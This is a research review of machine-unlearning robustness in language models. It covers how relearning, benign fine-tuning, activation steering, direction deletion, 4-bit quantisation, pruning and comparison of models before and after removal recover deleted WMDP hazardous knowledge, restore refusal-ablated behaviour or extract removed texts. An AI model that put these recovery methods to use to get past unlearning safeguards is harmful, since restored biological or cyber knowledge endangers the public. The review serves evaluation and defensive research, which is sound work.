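Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They chose strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. Three of their datasets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining, its main training on a very large body of text. These were the dates of twentieth-century events, general academic questions and the filtered WMDP questions. On all three, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out questions to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. Even when they made RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining recovered most of the event dates.

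The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery rate means a score of about 53%, which is roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. In that case, a model that recovered nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42%.

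This affects how to read the result for the invented birth years, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU again failed to remove them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the years beforehand, that is not far above guessing, so these two methods came close to removing knowledge added by fine-tuning, although they had failed on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but if they are right, TOFU and other benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may exaggerate how well a method would remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

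*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeated the held-out test in 2026 with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on other questions raised it to 54.6%. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and rose to 49.8%, recovering about 60% of the loss. RMU had damaged the model more in the biology test, cutting its score on general academic questions from 65.1% to 45.5%. The 2024 finding therefore still holds for RMU, but newer methods can resist retraining much better. With the most resistant method in the cybersecurity test, retraining raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

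The test also cannot distinguish recovering a skill from learning it anew. If a model practises on some programming problems and then solves others, it may have learned to program from the practice, however the problems are split. Deeb and Roger say that, for this reason, their method cannot evaluate the unlearning of capabilities. Hazardous knowledge is partly skill, but the clearest evidence of recovery is about isolated facts.

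### Related subjects and similar sentences

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked whether someone could restore removed knowledge with material that is easy to get and harmless in itself. They distinguished relearning from learning, and tried to choose training texts that did not contain enough information to answer the test questions.

On TOFU, a benchmark about made-up authors, researchers picked one book by each forgotten author, fine-tuned the model on questions that never mentioned that book, and checked whether it could name the book. On Who's Harry Potter, a benchmark for forgetting the novels, they fine-tuned the model on passages that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and checked whether it could supply the name. In both tests, the model produced the missing words more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light.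 Recovery was harder after more unlearning, and additional relearning did not always help. The TOFU test is better evidence about ordinary facts, because the Harry Potter test concerns a single, very famous name.

For WMDP, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on general public information about related subjects. They then asked it 70 questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade its answers on a ten-point scale. Gradient ascent had reduced the average grade to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2, close to the grade before unlearning. But the grade reflects how relevant and useful an answer looks, and the unlearned model had been producing strings of broken words, so some of the increase probably comes from the model writing in sentences again.

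Hu and colleagues thought that the training texts restored the forgotten texts because the two were related. In a simplified example, they found that relearning one keyword brought back another more easily when the two were more strongly correlated. Results on a later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this, since texts closer in subject to the forgotten material restored more of it.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that comparison flawed because BLUR's sets of training texts differed in size, and models trained for longer on the larger ones. With equal training, most of the advantage of closely related texts disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

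They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. To test this, they made models forget the full names of TOFU authors, then trained them on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. After enough gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, although they appeared in its questions. Training on the second set, which contained none of those names, restored them quickly.

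The model seems to have recovered the names because unlearning had mostly removed the openings of its answers. Answers in TOFU follow a pattern, such as "The full name of the author is" followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the model's error on each part and found that unlearning had raised it more for the repeated phrase than for the name. After retraining on the same phrase with other authors, the model could continue with the right name.

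If this is correct, a company that sells fine-tuning cannot rely on screening customers' data for forbidden subjects, because data on an innocent subject may restore the removed material if it has the same form. It may also partly explain why Deeb and Roger's models recovered so much, since their training and test questions had the same multiple-choice format. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, because a familiar format can only help a model give a date that it still stores.

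Recovery can also spread between subjects. When Dang and colleagues attacked their unlearned models with methods aimed at biology, the models recovered cybersecurity knowledge as well.

### Forgetting that relearning cannot reverse

The experiments so far mostly test whether knowledge comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) also looked for conditions under which it doesn't. They compared six main methods: gradient ascent, two versions of it that also protect a retain set, negative preference optimisation (NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent), NPO with a retain set, and training on random labels. The forget sets came from scientific abstracts, code and mathematics problems, and the main models were Yi-6B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also tested RMU, three more methods and several other models.

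They classify the results using two differences:

drop after unlearning = original score − unlearned score

drop after relearning = original score − relearned score

Forgetting is catastrophic if the first drop is large for both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if the second drop is close to zero for the forget set. This gives four combinations, and developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The definitions have no exact cut-offs, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to set.

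After a single removal request, forgetting was mild and reversible. In Yi-6B, for example, the weakest version of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4%, and relearning restored accuracy to about 77% after two of the other methods. Developers may receive many requests over time, so the researchers also ran a hundred in a row. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B at three step sizes. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

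| Step size, relative to the smallest | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned | Internal distance, unlearned | Internal distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

The models in the last two rows both looked ruined before relearning, but one recovered almost completely and the other hardly at all.

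The relearning here used the entire forget set, so the scores on that set reflect both recovered knowledge and new learning. Two of them are higher than the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's internal representations, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the texts in the test. The retain set gives better evidence of recovery, because the model in the middle row was not trained on those texts during relearning, yet its accuracy on them rose from 6.2% to 65.0%. That knowledge must have survived in the weights while the model could barely use it.

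#### Measuring the change inside the model

Accuracy did not distinguish the two ruined models, so Xu and colleagues compared them internally using four measures. The first compares the main direction in which a layer's activations vary before and after unlearning. The second is how far the layer's average activation has moved, and the internal distance in the table is this movement averaged over all layers. The third, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the pattern of similarities between inputs in a layer matches the pattern before unlearning. The fourth, Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

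After a single request, all four barely changed. After a hundred requests, the internal distance was about 12 in the ruined model that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't. Developers could calculate this distance before any relearning, and a small distance may be a sign that an apparently successful removal is shallow. They would need to calibrate the measure for each model, and a large distance can also mean that unlearning has destroyed the whole model.

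Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating unlearning as a small error added to each layer. The change in the output is then approximately

effects of each layer's error alone + effects of pairs of errors + effects of larger groups

Small errors matter mainly near the output, where they can change which word scores highest. If the right word has a score of 5.1 and a wrong one has 5.0, a change of 0.2 is enough to make the answer wrong, even though the earlier layers work as before. Large errors spread over many layers compound. If each of 30 layers makes a signal 1% too strong, it ends up about 35% too strong, but at 10% per layer it ends up at more than 17 times its correct strength. This is an intuition about why recovery fails, and it doesn't prove that the information is gone.

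#### One apparently irreversible case

Xu and colleagues achieved lasting forgetting without ruining the model, with a method that changes only influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on part of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In another, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%.

They call this case "seemingly" irreversible, and the caution is justified because the relearning data included none of the forget set. In their main experiments, as little as a tenth of that set was enough to restore the models. The method also noticeably damaged what the developer wanted to keep, lowering accuracy on the retain set by about 10 points in the first run and 14 in the second.

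### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

In their refusal experiment, Glass and colleagues showed that a behaviour can return even when the edit that removed it remains almost entirely in place. They deleted the refusal direction from some models and only weakened it in others. Because they knew exactly what they had changed, they could measure how much of the edit fine-tuning reversed.

If E is the change that the edit made to the weights and U is the change that fine-tuning made afterwards, the share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

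share reversed = −(U · E) / (E · E)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose a model has the weights (5, 2), and an edit changes them to (0, 2), so E is (−5, 0). Fine-tuning then moves the weights to (0.03, 4), so U is (0.03, 2). The share reversed is 0.15 / 25, or 0.6%. Fine-tuning has changed the model considerably, but hardly any of the change leads back towards the 5.

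Across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average. (The 0.4% average given earlier compares only the strength of the weights along the edited direction.) Fine-tuning changed the weights along that direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one, but in a pattern almost at right angles to the original. A full ablation destroys the original values, and training on general instruction data does little to push the weights back toward them.

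Recovery varied widely between models. After the edit, Llama 3 8B refused 4% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning raised this to 45%, less than half its original 98%. SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, also fell to 4% but returned to 62%, slightly above its original 60%. Even so, the edit was probably still suppressing some of SOLAR's refusals, because the same fine-tuning raised the unedited model's refusal rate to 79%.

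Glass and colleagues also made the five models give shorter answers. The edit cut average length from 108 to 61 tokens (words or pieces of words), and fine-tuning on the same instructions raised it only to 69. They attribute the difference to the data, which included some refusals but little that specifically rewarded long answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of refusals in the data.

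They also did not find out how the models learned to refuse again. The models may have used other circuits that already supported refusal, or built new ones. An intact edit in the weights therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is still gone, so developers have to test for it again after further training.

For unlearned knowledge, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change unlearning had made to activations along their main directions. But very different weights can produce similar activations, so the activations can return to roughly their old values without the weights doing so. Neither this result nor the earlier one implies exact inversion.

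### What a higher multiple-choice score can mean

In a small 2026 test, one researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. Each version had unlearned WMDP's biology material by a different method. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows the unlearned models' scores on those questions and on MMLU, the broad academic test, before and after the mathematics training.

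| Unlearning method | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| A variant of RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| A variant of NPO | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

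All six biology scores rose. In the last row, MMLU also rose by about 30 points, so the training seems to have repaired a broken model. In the other five, general knowledge improved little or not at all, so the training seems more likely to have restored biology knowledge specifically. Mathematics problems can't teach biology, so the models appear to have recovered knowledge they already had.

The researcher then read explanations that the models gave for their answers, mainly answers that had become correct after a different intervention, which deleted a direction from the activations without any training. The reasoning supported only 40% of these answers for the RMU model and 47% for its variant. In the remaining cases, the model picked the right option but gave no real support for it, contradicted it or wrote incoherently. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar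 pattern.

Even on questions these models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the earlier unlearning, so it doesn't show that more than half of the recovery was fake. The samples were also small. But if 40% is the right share of well-supported answers for the RMU model after mathematics training, they would account for only about 17 points of its 41-point gain. That is still a substantial recovery, though far from the near-complete one that the score suggests.

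#### Questions that a model can answer without the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* reports that three models all correctly answered the same 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions when they saw only the answer options. A model that got those 405 right and guessed on the other 868 would score about 49%. A damaged model that rises from 25% to 49% may therefore have regained only the ability to spot which option looks right. This could explain the 49.3% that the NPO model reached in the mathematics test, but the RMU model's 69.5% is much too high. The estimate is rough, because choosing well among the options can require some biology.

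The questions also don't fully match the texts that developers use for forgetting. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many matches were coincidental. Many of the questions thus depend on knowledge from elsewhere in pretraining. If unlearning makes a model fail these questions too, it has probably blocked a broad subject area, and retraining may raise the score by lifting that block. One can't tell from the score whether the model has recovered the particular contents of the forget texts.

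*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives another example of relearning repairing a model's general abilities. In a Zephyr model that had undergone gradient ascent, relearning raised the hazardous-knowledge score by 16.5 points, but general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. Three badly damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B stayed broken after relearning and regained at most 1.2 points. A low recovery score can therefore mean that the model no longer works.

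These problems affect some headline results more than others. The TOFU results are fairly secure because a model can't guess an invented book title or find it by eliminating options. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, but they compared each unlearned model with the original after the same training, so practice with the format should have helped both models. A rise in WMDP score alone is the weakest evidence. It becomes much more convincing if general ability stays level, the model can also answer without seeing the options, and a model that never had the knowledge gains little from the same training.

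## Experiments that recover knowledge without teaching it again

Retraining leaves some doubt about whether a model retained an answer or learned it again. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model in a way that adds no facts about the subject, such as deleting a direction from its activations or rounding its weights. If a model that could no longer name the capital of Peru says "Lima" after someone rounds its weights, the model must still have contained the answer.

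A failed recovery proves much less than a successful one, since the researchers may not have found the right change. Łucki and colleagues therefore count the unlearning of hazardous knowledge as unsuccessful if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with data almost unrelated to the removed subject.

Lucky guesses are not a serious problem in these tests. A model that guesses on all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions will almost always score within four points of 25%. But the earlier cautions about multiple-choice tests still apply.

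### Deleting what unlearning added

Łucki and colleagues worked with three versions of Zephyr 7B. One had been trained with RMU, which scrambles activations on unwanted topics, and another with NPO and a retain set. The third had ordinary safety training, which taught it to decline questions on the same hazardous subjects. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in per cent. Unmodified Zephyr scored 64.4%. The researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusing in words did not by itself lower a model's score.

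| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Deleting directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Setting a small set of weights to zero | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

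Deleting directions fully restored the RMU model's score and left its general knowledge unchanged, at about 57% on MMLU. RMU therefore seems to have left the knowledge in the model and added a disturbance that stopped the later layers from using it. If the activations had all reached RMU's single target point, they would have remained identical to one another after a direction was deleted. So either they never reached that point, or the deletion removed the disturbance before it took effect.

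The researchers found these directions by comparing the RMU model with the original, which still had the knowledge. Each direction was the same for every question, so the comparison could not have leaked the answers. They allowed a different direction at each layer. Other researchers had earlier deleted one direction throughout the network and reached only 54.2%, so a single direction does not account for the whole disturbance.

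Reading answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers worked barely better than guessing, even though the model still contained the knowledge. This weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues, who found that simple probes recovered little from their RMU models. A probe can fail because the information is gone or because the disturbance hides it.

NPO was harder to reverse, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply. They may be right, but deleting directions also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so damage from the intervention could explain some of the missing recovery. A model that only picks out plausible options could also reach the recovered score of 45.1%. The NPO result is therefore weak evidence for both removal and recovery.

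Ordinary safety training held up better than RMU in four of the five interventions, even though unlearning was meant to be stronger. The exception was reading the intermediate layers, which recovered more knowledge from the safety-trained model.

A model that fully recovers its score probably hasn't recovered all of its usable knowledge. With some prefixes, the RMU model answered in normal sentences again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best scores did not always restore normal conversation. The earlier check of RMU models' written explanations supports the same conclusion.

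### Steering towards a subject

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, added a direction instead of deleting one. They took questions about Harry Potter, replaced the identifying names with unrelated ones, and subtracted the model's activations on the altered questions from those on the originals. The resulting steering vector roughly represents "this is about Harry Potter". It comes entirely from the unlearned model, so it can't add facts from elsewhere.

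They tested whether someone who doesn't already know an answer could recognise it, because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is otherwise of little use. For each of 62 questions, they sampled 2,000 responses and checked whether the most frequent words pointed to the correct ones. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 means the correct responses always stand out. The original Llama 2 model scored 0.98. The version that had unlearned Harry Potter scored 0.75, and steering raised its score to 0.92. For a small subset of questions, steering made the correct answer slightly rarer.

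The method failed on narrower facts. The researchers asked 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors, who stand in for private individuals. For almost all of the questions, steering left the correct answer as rare as before or made it rarer. They also asked 20 questions about single facts, such as a person's mother tongue, that an edit had replaced in GPT-2 XL. Steering weakened the false answer but did not bring back the true one. In the two examples they show, the true answer ranked fairly high, but only because the person's name suggested it.

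Seyitoğlu and colleagues think the difference comes from how many connections each fact has in the model. Harry Potter's best friend appears in books, scripts, articles and fan posts, so a model can retrieve his name from the school, the adventures or the dialogue. It may have learned an invented author's birthplace from one sentence. Pushing the model towards the general subject could therefore restore many connections to the friend's name but none to the birthplace.

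This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in several other ways. Each used a different model and unlearning method, and the facts about the invented authors came from fine-tuning, while those about Harry Potter came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger found that two unlearning methods came close to removing invented birth years added by fine-tuning, so the details about the invented authors may have been removed too. The single edited facts are less likely to have been removed, because *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* used only the edited weights to restore the original outputs after edits of this kind. A fairer test would make one model unlearn famous and obscure facts by the same method, then steer it towards both.

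### How rounding can undo an edit

Computers usually store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights to a smaller set of values so the model takes up less memory. A 4-bit version allows only 16 values within each block of weights. People routinely compress open-weight models this way to run them on cheaper hardware, so quantisation could bring back a removed capability without anyone intending it.

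The basic method is

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Δ = largest weight in the block / 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits, Δ is the gap between neighbouring values, and "largest" ignores minus signs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the example of a block whose largest weight is 200. The gap is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits.

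Suppose unlearning changes one weight in this block from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the edit disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the edit remains.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) notes that a change vanishes exactly when the old and new values round to the same number. Whether they do depends on the weight's starting value as well as the size of the change. Going from 36 to 39 also adds 3, but it crosses the boundary at 37.5, so the rounded weight jumps from 25 to 50. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, adding 3 moves 12% of them across one. Each of those rounded weights changes by 25, so the average change across all weights is still 3. Rounding turns a small change to every weight into a large change to a few, and leaves the rest exactly as they would be in a rounded copy of the original model.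 When the edit is tiny, the rounded edited model is almost the same as the rounded original.

Unlearning tends to make only tiny changes to a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers typically use training steps at least ten times smaller than in ordinary training, and penalise changes to the model's behaviour on the retain set. Both choices protect the model's other abilities and keep the new weights close to the old ones.

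Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a second explanation. They argue that the model forgets only within a narrow range of weight values, and that rounding knocks it out of that range. Near a minimum, where the gradient is zero, an error in one weight raises the loss by about

½ × curvature × error²

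An error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 when the curvature is 2 and by 1 when it is 200. A plot of one unlearned model's loss along two random directions showed that the loss for forgetting rose much more steeply than the loss for retained material. This would explain why rounding harms the forgetting more than the model's other abilities, though two directions out of billions are weak evidence.

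Both explanations may be partly right. Adding random noise to the weights, as large as the rounding error, could help separate them. If only the narrow range matters, noise should bring the knowledge back about as well as rounding does. If the knowledge returns because old and new weights round to the same values, noise should work much less well.

### Results on news articles and novels

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how well several models answered questions about the forgotten news articles, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. Both unlearning methods in the table include a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained articles.

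| Model | Before rounding | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | not reported | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

Rounding to 8 bits did little, but at 4 bits the unlearned models scored almost as high as the rounded original. The gradient-ascent model also recovered on the retained articles, rising from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the rounded original's 48.2. Rounding seems to have cancelled the whole edit, including its damage. More sophisticated 4-bit rounding methods gave nearly the same results. The model trained by gradient ascent without any protection for other abilities still scored zero, but only because the training had ruined it.

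Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods with such protection, models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These percentages depend on the baseline. In the paper's example, the figure before rounding is a share of the original model's score, and the figure after rounding is a share of the rounded original's lower score. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to 54% for the news articles, but this is not an independent replication, since their baseline scores are the same as Zhang's. Their 54% matches the average for word-for-word memory when the denominator is the original model's score before rounding. Dividing the same scores by the rounded original's score gives about 92%. The second comparison seems better for judging how much of the edit survived, because rounding also harms models that never unlearned anything.

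#### Results that do not fit

A separate attempt on the same benchmark found little recovery. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes 4-bit rounding as a cause of failed unlearning, but in its own baseline tests most memory scores fell after rounding. On the news articles there was often nothing to restore. One gradient-ascent model scored 63.1 before rounding, compared with 63.7 for the original model, so it had hardly forgotten anything.

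Their results on the novels are a better counterexample. Two gradient-ascent models reproduced none of the forgotten text before or after rounding, and both could still answer questions about retained material. Zhang and colleagues' equivalent models went from 0 to 17.9 and from 13.0 to 75.6 after rounding. The two groups apparently started from different models for the novels, which may partly explain the difference.

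A fall in these scores doesn't show that knowledge has gone, either. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) note in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that rounding can make a model write less well, which lowers the overlap between its output and the correct answer, regardless of what it knows. A rise also doesn't always mean that the model has recovered knowledge. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score on the forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, but only to 28.8, still below the 33.1 of Zhang's retrained model. On the novels, the score fell by 5.4 points.

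In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) used gradient ascent on TOFU to train an unlearning adapter for Llama 3 8B. Rounding the adapter to 4 bits raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2%. When they merged the adapter into the model and rounded the result to 4 bits, accuracy did not recover, which is the opposite of what Zhang's results would suggest. But their 8-bit tests gave exactly zero for every method, including several that had removed very little knowledge and scored above 55% both before rounding and at 4 bits. That looks like a measurement fault, so the other figures need some caution.

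### Two small studies that disagree

In 2026, two researchers working separately tested compression on TOFU. Both also tried pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero. Pruning can cancel an edit in much the same way as rounding. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.0004 to 0.0006, pruning sets it to 0, as it would have done with the original weight.

The first researcher used Llama 3.1 8B and found that much of the knowledge came back. The second used Llama 3.2 1B and concluded that ordinary compression was not a practical way to reverse unlearning. Both measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer. To put their results on one scale, the table uses

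share recovered = (compressed − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

where the original models scored 0.992 and 0.881. GradDiff is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

| Model | Method | Probability after unlearning | Recovered at 4 bits | Recovered with 20% pruned | Recovered with 30% pruned |
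|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GradDiff | 0.028 | 67% | 99% | 94% |
| 8B | RMU | 0.067 | 63% | 97% | 94% |
| 8B | SimNPO | 0.088 | 13% | 27% | 94% |
| 1B | NPO | 0.209 | 22% | 42% | not reported |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.075 | 3% or less | not reported | 3% or less |
| 1B | IdkDPO | 0.017 | 3% or less | not reported | 3% or less |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different methods. In the 8B model, the most knowledge came back after unlearning with GradDiff and RMU. The second researcher left both out because they had either failed to remove the knowledge from the 1B model or broken the model. Only SimNPO was tested in both studies, and little of the knowledge it removed came back at 4 bits in either.

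The best case in the 1B model also started from incomplete forgetting. NPO left the probability at 0.209, while a model that had never seen the facts scored 0.116. Pruning a fifth of the weights raised it to about 0.49, but in the 20 answers the researcher read, the pruned model still didn't produce the forgotten names, titles or awards. The probability is averaged over every word of an answer, so some of the rise may come from predictable phrasing. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), the testing framework both researchers used, similarly warns that text-overlap scores can reward a sentence template rather than its content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that unlearning on TOFU mostly removed the openings of answers, so the openings may also return first.

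Other results on the same 1B model suggest that its stability was not due to chance. Lee and colleagues trained 150 unlearned versions of it with eight methods and scored how stable various measurements were under 4-bit rounding, with 1 meaning no change. The score for answer probability averaged 0.924 among the versions that had forgotten the targeted knowledge and still worked well. By the same formula, the 8B GradDiff model would score 0.08.

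An unlearned model can be stable under rounding and still retain some of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues also inserted the unlearned models' activations into the original model and checked whether it could still predict the forgotten facts from them. On their scale, 0 means that the knowledge is intact and 1 means that it is as absent as in a model that never had it. A score of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the facts from models that hadn't. The versions of NPO, SimNPO and IdkDPO that did best on the usual tests scored 0.62, 0.74 and 0.69, all below that threshold, so some of the knowledge evidently remained.

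#### What weight changes explain

The first researcher also measured how much each method changed the weights. SimNPO changed them about twice as much as GradDiff and three to four times as much as RMU, which fits its smaller recovery at 4 bits. But RMU made the smallest changes, and recovery after it was slightly lower than after GradDiff, so the size of the change isn't the only factor.

The location of the changes seemed to matter for pruning. In one type of matrix, 76% of GradDiff's largest changes were in the smallest 10% of weights. The study did not explain why, but the number format used in training may have rounded away changes to the larger weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02 but only 0.000008 apart near 0.001. Adding 0.00003 would therefore change a weight of about 0.001 but not one of about 0.02.

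Even so, the location of the largest changes can't fully explain the results. Pruning 10% of the weights should have removed many of those changes, but it recovered only 16% of the gap for GradDiff, while pruning 20% recovered 99%. The model with 20% pruned also had a higher general score on other questions than the unpruned model (0.637 versus 0.465). A developer who looked only at that score would have seen an improvement without learning that the forgotten facts had returned.

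The largest unexplained difference is in the results for SimNPO. Pruning 30% of the weights recovered 94% of the gap in the 8B model and almost none in the 1B model, on the same benchmark and measure. Model size may explain this, or the 1B version may have had stronger unlearning, since the first researcher trained the models and the second downloaded ready-made ones. Neither reported repeating the experiment with different random seeds. Training SimNPO at several strengths on both sizes of model, then compressing every version in the same way, would show whether model size or unlearning strength matters.

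## What the models before and after removal reveal together

Rounding or steering an unlearned model requires only that model. Many people also have the version from before the removal, because developers keep old checkpoints for audits and rollbacks, and anyone who downloaded an earlier open-weight release still has it. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives the exact weight change, and comparing the two models can also reveal which texts the developer removed. If the original model is secret, several fine-tuned versions of it may be enough to calculate its weights.

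### Early attacks on classifiers

The first attacks of this kind targeted models that sort images into classes. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) observes that, apart from randomness in training, the models before and after unlearning differ only because of the removed data. Its attack treats the difference in weights as an approximate gradient and searches for an image that would have produced it. According to the survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), the attack requires the weights of both models, but someone who can only query them can still infer the class of the removed images.

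*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes another way to find a forgotten class. An attacker tries to reconstruct a typical example of each class from the unlearned model. If this fails for one class, that class is probably the forgotten one.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* found that an auditor who already has a text can detect with very high confidence whether a model has unlearned it. Reconstructing an unknown text is harder, and the method used for images works poorly on models that generate text because the search has no class label to guide it.

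### Extracting text by comparing predictions

*Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, compares the two models' predictions instead of their weights. It mainly studies exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the removed data. The new model then contains nothing from that data, so any leak must come from the old model or from comparing the two.

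Their attack scores each possible next word by

log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two models give to the word, and q estimates how likely it is in the removed texts. Setting w to 0 gives the new model's predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the old model's. The attack uses a value above 1, which goes past the old model in the direction of the removed data. This is a kind of overshoot, applied to predictions rather than weights.

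Suppose a removed text states that a bakery opened in 1987. The old model assigns a probability of 35% to "1990" and 30% to "1987", and the new model assigns them 40% and 10%. Either model alone would therefore give the wrong year. With w = 2, the score p_old² / p_new is about 0.31 for "1990" and 0.90 for "1987", so combining the models gives the right year.

A word with a very low probability in both models can also get a high score if its probability is even lower in the new model. The attack therefore excludes words that are far less likely in the old model than that model's most likely word.

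To test this, Wu and colleagues made the old model by fine-tuning a public model on a set of texts. They made the new model by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the public model on the same texts, minus a randomly chosen tenth. The attacker knew the question or the first half of each removed text and had to produce the rest. The table shows the percentage of removed texts for which the attacker produced the rest word for word.

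| Removed texts | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU answers | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU answers | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| TOFU answers | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

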